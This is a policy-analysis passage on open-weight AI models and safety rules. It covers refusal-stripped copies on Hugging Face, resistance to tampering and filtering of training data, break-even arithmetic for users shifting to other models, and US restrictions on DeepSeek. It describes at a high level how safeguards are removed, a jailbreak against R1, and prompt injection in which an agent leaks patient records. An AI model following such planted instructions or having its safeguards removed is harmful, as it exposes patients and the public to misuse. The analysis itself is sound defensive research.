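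The altered models evidently retained the distinction, although a probe cannot show whether a model uses the information it contains. A host or hospital might therefore be able to detect dangerous requests from a copy's internal signals, much as Anthropic's newer weapons filters do. This would not help against someone who had weakened the refusals on purpose, because they would have no reason to install such a filter.

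### Copies that people have altered on purpose

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, mostly in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers. These copies remain if Hugging Face deletes the model they were made from.

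Someone who wants such a model can choose one derived from a Western model instead of a Chinese one. Of the models and related files that 10a Labs collected, about 57 percent came from Western models, most often Llama, and 38 percent from Chinese ones.

The most capable open-weight models are harder to alter. Tse and colleagues point out that running or retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. About 41 percent of the models in 10a Labs' collection had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, once a well-resourced group alters a large model and releases it, others can download the result. Williams and colleagues note that people can also raise the risk without weakening a model's refusals, by making it better at tasks that have harmful uses.

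### Making open weights harder to misuse

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but those added after pretraining have held up poorly. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attack these safeguards, even the best last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed the 8 to 9 percent of documents that contained several terms linked to biological threats. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered data.

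The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of specialised biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added later. Further training on harmless material did not restore the knowledge either. A filtered model might still stop refusing requests, as many models did in Cao and colleagues' tests, but it would know less about the filtered subject.

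The main weakness is that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A safeguard added after pretraining made this harder, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. They add that a person who can find such text could also read it without the model.

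Filtering alone performed much worse in another experiment. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and measured how much medical text a model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model with about one billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens. Adding a step that pushed the model away from medical knowledge throughout pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

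This is a large improvement, but the amount is still tiny compared with the original training, which used about 20 tokens per parameter:

2.09 million ÷ (1.03 billion × 20) ≈ 0.01 percent

The two studies are hard to compare because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer specialised questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text. A model may regain that ability much faster than the ability to answer questions, because some of the improvement could come from picking up vocabulary and style. Neither study tested whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. In *DETER*, the advantage of active suppression over filtering grew with the size of the model, but nobody knows whether this would continue in models hundreds of times larger.

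Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole areas of science and does little to preserve general habits such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be poorly suited to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. In biology, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that further training on such viruses improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities.

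*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that closed developers could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the complete one. An open-weight developer could similarly publish only the filtered weights, but security teams could not then run the complete model on their own machines.

Developers rarely report how well their safeguards resist tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tamper-resistance tests before release. Developers can release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before wider access began, and that Z.ai published the weights last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models to their origin when problems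 appear after release, because prevention alone is not reliable.

### What users gain from running a model themselves

A company that runs a model on its own properly secured server does not have to send its data to the developer or a host. This matters most for confidential records and for places without a reliable internet connection. Closed models and hosted open-weight models do not offer the same protection, because someone else's computers process the prompts.

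Outsiders can also examine an open-weight model in ways that a closed service rarely allows. Cao and colleagues could compare the internals of 138 altered models only because they had the weights. The release of DeepSeek's R1 similarly let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Without information about the training data, however, outsiders can test how a model behaves but may struggle to find out why. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

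A developer can't withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, companies running GLM or Kimi on their own servers kept their models. The developer also can't change a downloaded model without the company's knowledge, so a system that passed its tests in March will still use the same weights in June. This is a drawback if someone discovers a serious danger in the model, because the developer can't recall the copies.

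### Two meanings of "DeepSeek is unsafe"

The Czech Republic's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, rated the threat from DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface as "High" on devices that connect to critical or essential systems. But its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) exempted DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally with no connection to the company's servers.

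Most of the agency's reasons concern DeepSeek's service. The company stores users' conversations in China, where the authorities can obtain them. The iPhone app sent some data without encryption. Soon after R1's launch, security researchers also found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

If a hospital downloads the weights and runs them on an isolated server, it avoids these problems. It should still ask its software suppliers which models they use, because the agency warns that another company's program may send data to DeepSeek without making this clear.

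Weaknesses in the model itself carry over to the hospital's copy. CAISI found that R1-0528 answered most malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and the same would be true of a hospital copy without added filters. This may be a small risk for the hospital, since it can limit access to its own staff, few of whom will make such requests. A chatbot for patients would need more protection.

Hijacking is probably the greater danger for a hospital. An agent that reads referral letters and emails could follow instructions an attacker planted in them and send out patient records, and keeping the server in Prague or Boston would not prevent this. The hospital could reduce the risk by choosing a model that better resists such attacks and limiting what the agent can do.

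Anyone who calls DeepSeek unsafe therefore needs to specify the product and the harm. Running a local copy instead of the app protects data much better against Chinese access, but it removes DeepSeek's filters and makes the hospital responsible for monitoring and repairs.

### How common each route is

No public dataset appears to break down open-weight model use by these four routes. OpenRouter's totals combine requests to developers' own services with requests to other hosts, and leave out models that people run themselves. Individual cases show only that businesses use several routes. Lindy chose a host, while Hugging Face's security team ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure.

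Download figures suggest that running models locally is popular among people who download them. Longpre and colleagues studied downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025. An account that repackages models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a personal computer, had 16.4 percent of the downloads, while DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 percent. Accounts belonging to individual users or online communities had more than half. Many of the models from these accounts were compressed versions or image generators, so the figure does not mean that half of the downloaded models had weakened safeguards.

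Download totals depend on how researchers count, and they do not measure use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models between November 2023 and March 2026. Longpre and colleagues found only 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds over roughly five years to August 2025, partly because they counted at most one download per user per day.

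Models without safeguards seem to be a small share of what is available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7 percent. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. But the most downloaded model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, accounted for 20 million of these and is a base model that Mistral published without safety training. The count therefore includes models that never had safeguards to remove, and the download figures do not measure how many people wanted a modified model.

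How people use altered copies is equally unclear. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models with their safeguards removed, and a language model classified 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have legitimate uses, and the largest group was general chatbots.

How much a shift reduces safety therefore depends on who moves as well as how many. A company that leaves a closed model to save money will often want a reliable host, which can still monitor use and add filters. A person who leaves because the model refused to help with a crime has more reason to run an altered open-weight model on a private computer, where nobody else can see the requests.

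## How much shifting would cancel a rule's safety gain

Arithmetic can show how a rule's safety gain from users who stay trades off against the loss from users who leave, but nobody has measured these quantities well enough to calculate the result for a real law.

### The break-even share

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *h* is the expected harm from one unit of use, such as a million tokens, on the covered model before the rule. "Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability.
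- *d* is the amount by which the rule reduces that harm.
- *a* is the expected harm from the same unit of use on the alternative.
- *s* is the share of the covered model's use that shifts to the alternative because of the rule.

Before the rule, each unit of use causes *h*. Afterwards, a share of 1 − *s* stays and causes *h* − *d*, while a share of *s* moves and causes *a*. The change in harm per unit is therefore:

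(1 − *s*)(*h* − *d*) + *sa* − *h* = −*d*(1 − *s*) + *s*(*a* − *h*)

The rule's gain from users who stay is *d*(1 − *s*), and the loss from users who leave is *s*(*a* − *h*). They cancel at the break-even share:

*s** = *d* ÷ (*d* + *a* − *h*)

The rule reduces harm if a smaller share of users than this leaves. The formula applies when *a* exceeds *h* − *d*, meaning the alternative is more harmful than the covered model is under the rule. Otherwise, users who leave do not add to the harm, and no amount of shifting can cancel the gain.

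The table uses invented numbers, with *h* = 10 and *d* = 2, so the rule makes the covered model 20 percent less harmful.

| Harm on the alternative (*a*) | Break-even share | Change in total harm if 10% of use shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 18% less |
| 15 | 29% | 13% less |
| 30 | 9% | 2% more |

The rule helps unless every user shifts, if the alternative is no more harmful than the covered model was before the rule (*a* = 10). But if the alternative is three times as harmful as that, the rule does more harm than good when one user in ten shifts.

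The safety tests described earlier are not enough to determine *a* and *h*, because harm also depends on how many people make dangerous requests and whether the answers work.

A cheap alternative may also lead people to use AI more. Suppose the alternative causes 15 units of harm per unit of use, and people who switch to it double their use. Each unit of use that leaves the covered model then results in 30 units of harm, and the break-even share falls from 29 to 9 percent.

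### Use that stops or moves to an older model

Not everyone who leaves a covered model goes to a riskier one. Some stop using AI for the task, and some choose another covered model, as most of the traceable Claude Fable 5 users did when they returned to Opus 4.8. To allow for this, *a* can stand for the average harm among everyone who leaves.

Take the case in which the alternative causes 30 units of harm. Suppose half of the people who leave go there, a quarter stop, and a quarter return to an older covered model that causes 10. The average is:

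(0.5 × 30) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.25 × 10) = 17.5

The break-even share rises from 9 to 21 percent, so more than twice as many users can shift to other models before the rule's safety gain disappears.

Assigning zero to people who stop using the software is misleading in one way, because the calculation counts only harm. A rule could score very well by making useful software so inconvenient that people gave it up. A full assessment would also count the value of the work they no longer did.

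### What the price estimates imply

The formula can also run backwards, to show how much a rule must reduce harm to make up for a given shift:

*d* = (*a* − *h*) × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The next table bases *s* on the strongest user response to price among the earlier estimates, and again assumes that covered models start with half of all use.

| Burden | Covered use that shifts | Reduction needed if *a* = 15 | Reduction needed if *a* = 30 |
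|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork for a company of Anthropic's size | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's redesigned weapons filters | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Anthropic's first weapons filters | 11% | 6% | 25% |

On this measure, a transparency law that adds only paperwork is worthwhile if it prevents even a little harm. The expensive filters have to prevent a good deal of harm, but they may do so, since blocking requests for help with weapons could plausibly cut harm from weapons by a quarter.

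These figures again cover only price, and refusals and identity checks could drive away far more users. Even if a rule removed all harm from the covered model, its break-even share would be only *h* ÷ *a*, or 67 percent when *a* = 15. Pornhub's owner reported an 80 percent fall in traffic in Louisiana. If an AI rule drove away the same share of use, and all of it went to a service with *a* = 15, total harm would rise by at least 20 percent (0.8 × 15 = 12, against 10 before).

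### When a few users cause most of the harm

The average harm per user doesn't show which users are leaving. Suppose 990 of a covered model's 1,000 users are ordinary people who each cause 1 unit of harm through mistakes, and the other ten are criminals who each cause 900. The average is still about 10. Suppose also that a rule reduces everyone's harm on this model by 20 percent, and the alternative increases everyone's harm by 50 percent.

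If all 990 ordinary users leave and the criminals stay, the rule still reduces total harm, because the departures add 495 units and the rule prevents 1,800 units by the criminals. If only four criminals leave, they add 1,800 units while the rule prevents 1,278 among the users who stay, so the rule increases total harm. The break-even share in this example could therefore range from 0.4 percent of users to more than 99 percent, depending on who leaves.

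Criminals have more reason than most people to leave closed models, because safeguards get in their way. But some have already left. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, open-weight models are "empirically common for some forms of misuse". A rule for closed models has no effect on a fraudster who already runs an altered copy of Llama. This weakens the argument that the rule would backfire, because the rule can't cause a switch that has already happened. It also weakens the case for the rule, which prevents less crime than a count of all AI-assisted crime would suggest.

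Would-be criminals also differ in skill and determination. The mathematical model in Commey (2026), *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunists who act only when it is easy. Sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model or find another route to the same ability. Opportunists may give up at the first refusal, so even removable safeguards can deter them. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, but the figure is illustrative, and the paper lists the number of opportunists as unmeasured.

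Opportunists are probably the group that matters most for a rule on closed models. If they give up after a refusal, the safety gain is larger than an estimate based on the average, but there is no gain from them if they instead search for an uncensored model, which takes a few minutes on Hugging Face.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

A single total for all harms can also be misleading, because one rule may increase some harms while reducing others. Moving to a weaker model with fewer safeguards makes scams easier but, for a while, the most difficult attacks harder.

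Suppose a rule against helping with major cyberattacks shifts 10 percent of use.

| | *h* | *d* | *a* | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm | 10 | 0.2 | 15 | 3% more |
| Catastrophic harm, alternative cannot yet do the attack well | 10 | 4 | 2 | 44% less |
| Catastrophic harm, alternative has caught up | 10 | 4 | 30 | 16% less |

Everyday harm rises slightly because the rule does little about it, but catastrophic harm falls a lot. The first row uses different units from the others, so adding the rows requires deciding how many frauds are as bad as one disaster.

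The value of *a* for catastrophic harm can change quickly. A calculation based on Kimi K3's failures in July 2026 would have been out of date by December, when its successor matched Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks.

Catastrophic harm may also not grow in proportion to use. If a single group can cause a disaster, the risk depends mainly on whether any group able and willing to cause one has a model that will help, and very little on whether 5 or 15 percent of ordinary customers have switched.

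### Protection that does not depend on customers

Some rules, such as the duties in SB 1047 and the AI Act to protect models against theft, reduce dangers that exist before a developer has sold anything. If spies steal a model's weights, the harm they do doesn't depend on how many people subscribe to it.

The break-in at Hugging Face was another danger of this kind. Commey writes that its main driver was IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards and that no customer could use. Better containment of that test would have protected Hugging Face even if every OpenAI customer had moved to DeepSeek.

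If *c* is the harm that a rule prevents in this way, divided by the original amount of use, the break-even share becomes:

*s** = (*c* + *d*) ÷ (*d* + *a* − *h*)

With *c* = 1 and *h* and *d* unchanged from the first table, it rises from 29 to 43 percent when *a* = 15, and from 9 to 14 percent when *a* = 30. A rule that covered only internal security would have no *d*, but it would also give customers little reason to leave, since it would not change the model's answers.

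### Weak rules that backfire without any switching

In some formal models, safety rules have perverse effects. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes one in which no user switches. One company creates a general-purpose AI model and spends money on making it safe. A second company adapts the AI model to a particular field and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

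In the paper's main example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Suppose a regulator requires the adapting company, but not the creator, to bring the product to at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the creator now knows that its partner must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety. It saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The adapting company does all the safety work and stops at 0.49, so the rule makes the product slightly less safe.

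Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. They also find that setting a minimum of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and increases both companies' earnings, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

The result depends on whether the creator can leave the work to its partner and whether costs rise steeply as one company does more of it. The paper has no data on whether AI companies behave like this. The result is a reason to be careful about laws that regulate only the companies that adapt models. Even if AI companies do behave this way, it is not an argument against frontier laws, which put their duties on the creator.

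*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) changes some of these assumptions and finds no such backfire. In its model, several adapting companies compete for customers, bargain with the creator over fees, and lose money when the model they adapt makes a mistake. The cost of safety is based on measured patterns in how AI models improve with more training data. Under these assumptions, a minimum standard for either the creator or the adapting companies never lowers their combined investment in safety.

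Tsoy's rules can still go wrong by being too strict, in which case companies may decline to use the model or the creator may leave the market. Use then stops rather than shifting elsewhere, because the paper includes only one creator and no open-weight rival. The paper also assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot, not catastrophes. The disagreement between the two papers suggests that the backfire can happen but depends on how companies share costs.

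### Who has to wait when a release is delayed

When a rule delays a model or limits it to approved customers, attackers and defenders both look for a substitute while they wait, and Commey asks who waits longest. Attackers may steal or distil a model, or download a foreign one. A small hospital's security team may have none of these options. If attackers find substitutes faster on average, the delay gives them an advantage over the people it was meant to protect.

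If *λ* is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). This is also the chance that an immediate public release would give the group something new. Commey's standard case assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year:

- 39 percent of attackers would still have no substitute.
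- 50 percent of defenders would still have none.

If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it would therefore help defenders more. But if attackers need five years and defenders eight months, the release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders'. In either case, opportunists get nearly the full benefit of the release, because they have almost no other route to a strong model.

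Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, a period of early access for selected defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access through the developer in 18.3 percent, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

These percentages depend on the assumptions chosen and don't measure how likely a policy is to be best in reality. Controlled access won in 7.7 percent of cases when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32.3 percent when the range was wider. The standard case also assumes that open weights bring much larger everyday benefits than controlled access, and this affects the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution does.

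No data settle the central assumption. Commey warns against treating AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking ability as a measure of how long attackers must wait. A model's release date does not show when a particular gang can use it well. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which is within an intelligence agency's budget but more than a small hospital can afford.

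Early access for defenders is the most promising way to reduce the harm from a delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws. Defenders must find, fix and test a flaw, then wait for users to install the repair, while attackers need only find it and write an exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model at once hardly helps defenders, because attackers also become faster. Giving it to defenders about 168 days earlier cuts the modelled frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

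This gain depends on attackers remaining one generation behind for the whole period. An open-weight model that caught up after four months would end the advantage early. The modeled success rates are also estimates by a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, not measurements of real attackers.

Commey gives a way to check whether such a head start is realistic. If defenders put their protection in place at rate *μ* and attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, the chance that defenders finish first within *τ* years is:

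*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With a one-year head start and the standard rates (*μ* = 2.5, *λ* = 0.95), this is about 70 percent. With slow defenders and fast attackers (*μ* = 0.5, *λ* = 4), it is 11 percent, and a longer head start would barely raise it. A rule that delays release therefore helps much more if defenders get the model during the delay and can act on what they find.

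### Rivals that catch up

The break-even formula treats the alternative as fixed, but a rule can make the alternative better or easier to adopt. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a new company competing with an established one that must meet a stricter safety standard. The new company can match the established one's performance with far less training data. It needs only a finite amount even if the established company has unlimited data, and that amount shrinks as the difference between their safety standards grows.

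This is the closest formal account of how duties on leading developers could help less careful rivals. It assumes that a company must give up some performance to gain safety, and the reverse. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. The refusals that sent security teams to GLM 5.2 fit it, but Anthropic's redesigned weapons filters improved safety while blocking fewer harmless requests. The more engineers can improve both at once, the less a safety rule helps a rival.

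Switching may also get easier with practice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that gets better at adapting one developer's model the longer it uses that model. This keeps the company with that developer unless its experience carries over to another model. Lindy's tests and gradual rollout probably would carry over.

How much activity moves out of a rule's reach also depends on what the rule applies to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to avoid stricter rules, among the problems that arise when countries regulate separately. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a tax on data centres encourages companies to move their computing elsewhere, while a tax on consumption is harder to avoid because customers stay where they are. By the same reasoning, safety duties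 that apply to anyone with users in New York should be harder to avoid by relocating than duties that apply only to companies that train models there.

A rule could slow the leading country while its rivals continue. In the mathematical model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), limits on development in the leading country can raise the risk of a global catastrophe by letting the follower catch up. Halving the rate at which the leader's advances spread to the follower delays that by 2.9 months and lowers the estimated risk by 11.2 percentage points. The delay is 1.3 months and the reduction 4.8 points if the growth of the follower's own research capacity is halved instead. These estimates assume a six-month lead and depend on how much the follower learns from the leader, which is hard to observe.

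*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which three competing laboratories get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months. A limit on research that applied to all three would stretch this to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less. Safety audits without a limit on speed do not slow the race at all, because each laboratory gains as much as before from being first. If so, an audit requirement alone would not give foreign rivals a chance to catch up.

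A pause in development can itself add risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power keeps growing while a laboratory pauses, so the laboratory advances faster afterwards. A 12-month pause at the start still reduces risk, because the laboratory's AI model is not very dangerous at that point. The same pause increases risk if it begins after about month 13, because the laboratory then spends the year with a more dangerous model. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of development, and the paper notes that a steeper rise could make even an early pause harmful.

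These models concern limits on the pace of development, which are much stricter than the transparency laws now in force. Transparency may even make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two profit-seeking companies may slow down without a government order if each fears a disaster that would end both their businesses. If the danger is low, both race. If each can hide its progress until it releases a model, restraint is harder to sustain, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before its rival responds. A duty to disclose internal progress would let the rival respond sooner, although the result assumes that both companies judge the danger correctly and would lose enough from a disaster to care.

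## Rules and support aimed at the alternatives themselves

The break-even share depends on how harmful the alternatives are, and governments can try to change that directly. They can restrict the use of certain models, warn companies against them, regulate hosts, test models and publish the results, support American open-weight models, or seek common rules with China. American officials and companies argued over most of these options in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The clearest restriction since then is a US order that removes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies but does not apply to private companies.

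### Whom each measure can reach

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a measure that takes effect after a model's release works only on people the government can find. Officials can easily find large hosts, banks, hospitals and their own contractors, all of which have a lot to lose by breaking the law. They will rarely find a fraudster who runs an altered copy on a private computer.

| Measure | Effect on hosts and law-abiding companies | Effect on someone misusing a private copy |
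|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Binds agencies and their suppliers | None |
| Ban on use by American companies | Binds all of them | Very little |
| Official warnings | Deter cautious companies | None |
| Duties on hosts | Bind hosts, but not companies that run models themselves | None |
| Testing after release | Helps them choose models and add filters | Helps defenders prepare, but leaves the copy unchanged |
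| Testing before release, in one country or by agreement | Gives them better-checked models | Can change the copy, if the developer fixes the model or holds it back |
| More American open-weight models | Gives them other suppliers | Gives them another model to alter |

### The Homeland Security order

The order against DeepSeek is based on a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Under this law, a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then decides for civilian agencies, while defence and intelligence officials decide for their own agencies.

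Under a DHS order, civilian agencies must immediately stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not cover national security systems. It is dated July 24, 2026, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish it until October 20. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, and the notice does not specify how to count them. If counted from July 24, the period ended four weeks before publication.

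Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal information, keeps it on servers in China, and has an iPhone app with serious security flaws. A copy of the weights on an isolated American server would avoid these problems. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted such copies from its warning for that reason, but DHS made no such exemption and said the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

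The order may have changed little in practice. It applies to 102 agencies, but no public disclosure shows any of them using DeepSeek in working systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Agencies may also struggle to find DeepSeek inside products they buy from others, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it would not by itself stop an agency from switching to Kimi or GLM. Such a switch would be another case of regrettable substitution, unless the new model were safer.

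The US order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies does not bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry objected that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far.

### Earlier bans and what happened to use

Similar restrictions began soon after DeepSeek released R1. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on government devices by executive action, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One governor's order also banned anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks. South Korea limited its use on government computers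 in February 2025.

South Korea went further and suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app for about two months, until the company changed how it handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so a fall in downloads would be a poor measure of how many Koreans stopped using DeepSeek. The suspension still gave the regulator some influence over a company that wanted Korean users, the same advantage the European Commission has over apps and paid services.

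Bans on DeepSeek on government devices have not stopped private use from growing. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state magazine, reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 9 percent in January 2026 to 18 percent in June. Other counts for June are higher. The growth suggests that private developers did not treat a government's caution about its own computers as a reason to avoid DeepSeek. It is not evidence that the bans failed, since they never applied to OpenRouter's customers.

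### The wider limits considered after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release on July 16 made a broader ban a serious possibility. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* cites a July 20 Axios report that Trump administration officials had repeatedly suggested restricting Chinese open models. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026), which also summarizes the reporting, adds that leading American developers had asked for a ban and that Politico expected no quick action from the Commerce Department.

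Officials were also considering sanctions. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a system for copying Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes two camps in Washington. One wanted Chinese models out of American infrastructure, while the other, mostly software engineers and technologists, warned of the cost.

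Sanctions usually forbid Americans to do business with the sanctioned company. Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore end American subscriptions to its service, but it is less clear how they would apply to a host that had downloaded the free weights and paid Moonshot nothing. A ban on using the weights would have to be explicit, and inspectors would need a way to tell which model a company was running.

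A ban would make it harder for ordinary companies to leave a regulated American model for a Chinese one. But in the earlier example of 990 ordinary users and ten criminals, it would mainly restrict the ordinary users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection in a July 27 statement, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

### The case against restrictions

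On July 22, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios on behalf of 179 technology founders and companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The association asked for safeguards against specific risks instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight AI. It said a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

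According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), the signatories called a cut-off a "tax on intelligence" because American startups would pay more and have fewer models to choose from, while foreign competitors kept using the same Chinese models. They wanted to keep access to Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 in particular.

The cost could be large. At the average mid-2025 prices given earlier, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones, a company that spent $100,000 a year on hosted open-weight models would pay about $800,000 for the same number of tokens from closed ones. Few companies would face the full increase, because others could switch to American open-weight models or a cheap closed one. The signatories have an interest in low prices, but Lindy's savings of about 90 percent show that the expense they describe is real for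 some businesses.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement dated July 24, brought in much larger companies. More than 270 organisations eventually signed, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Google. They argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one provider, and let outside researchers find and fix vulnerabilities. They ask the government to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, help startups and researchers get computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

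Some of these signatories are large companies. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. They benefit from having many models to host, while a company that depends on selling its own closed model benefits from having fewer rivals. But their point about competition does not depend on who makes it. A ban on Chinese models would remove some of the cheapest competitors to closed American ones, and buyers would probably pay more.

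In the statement covered by Chow (2026), *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, the signatories write that restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas". This is a prediction about developers, and they offer no figures for it. Chow presents the statement as a warning that limits would send more users to Chinese AI, but it never mentions China. The signatories also concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

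### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Both companies sell closed models and would gain from limits on open-weight rivals. David Sacks and other critics suspected them of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors.

When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" in *Open weights and AI for all* and said the country needed both. In July 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work. A few days later, OpenAI signed the joint statement.

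Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign the joint statement, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his July 27 statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the joint statement about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to produce.

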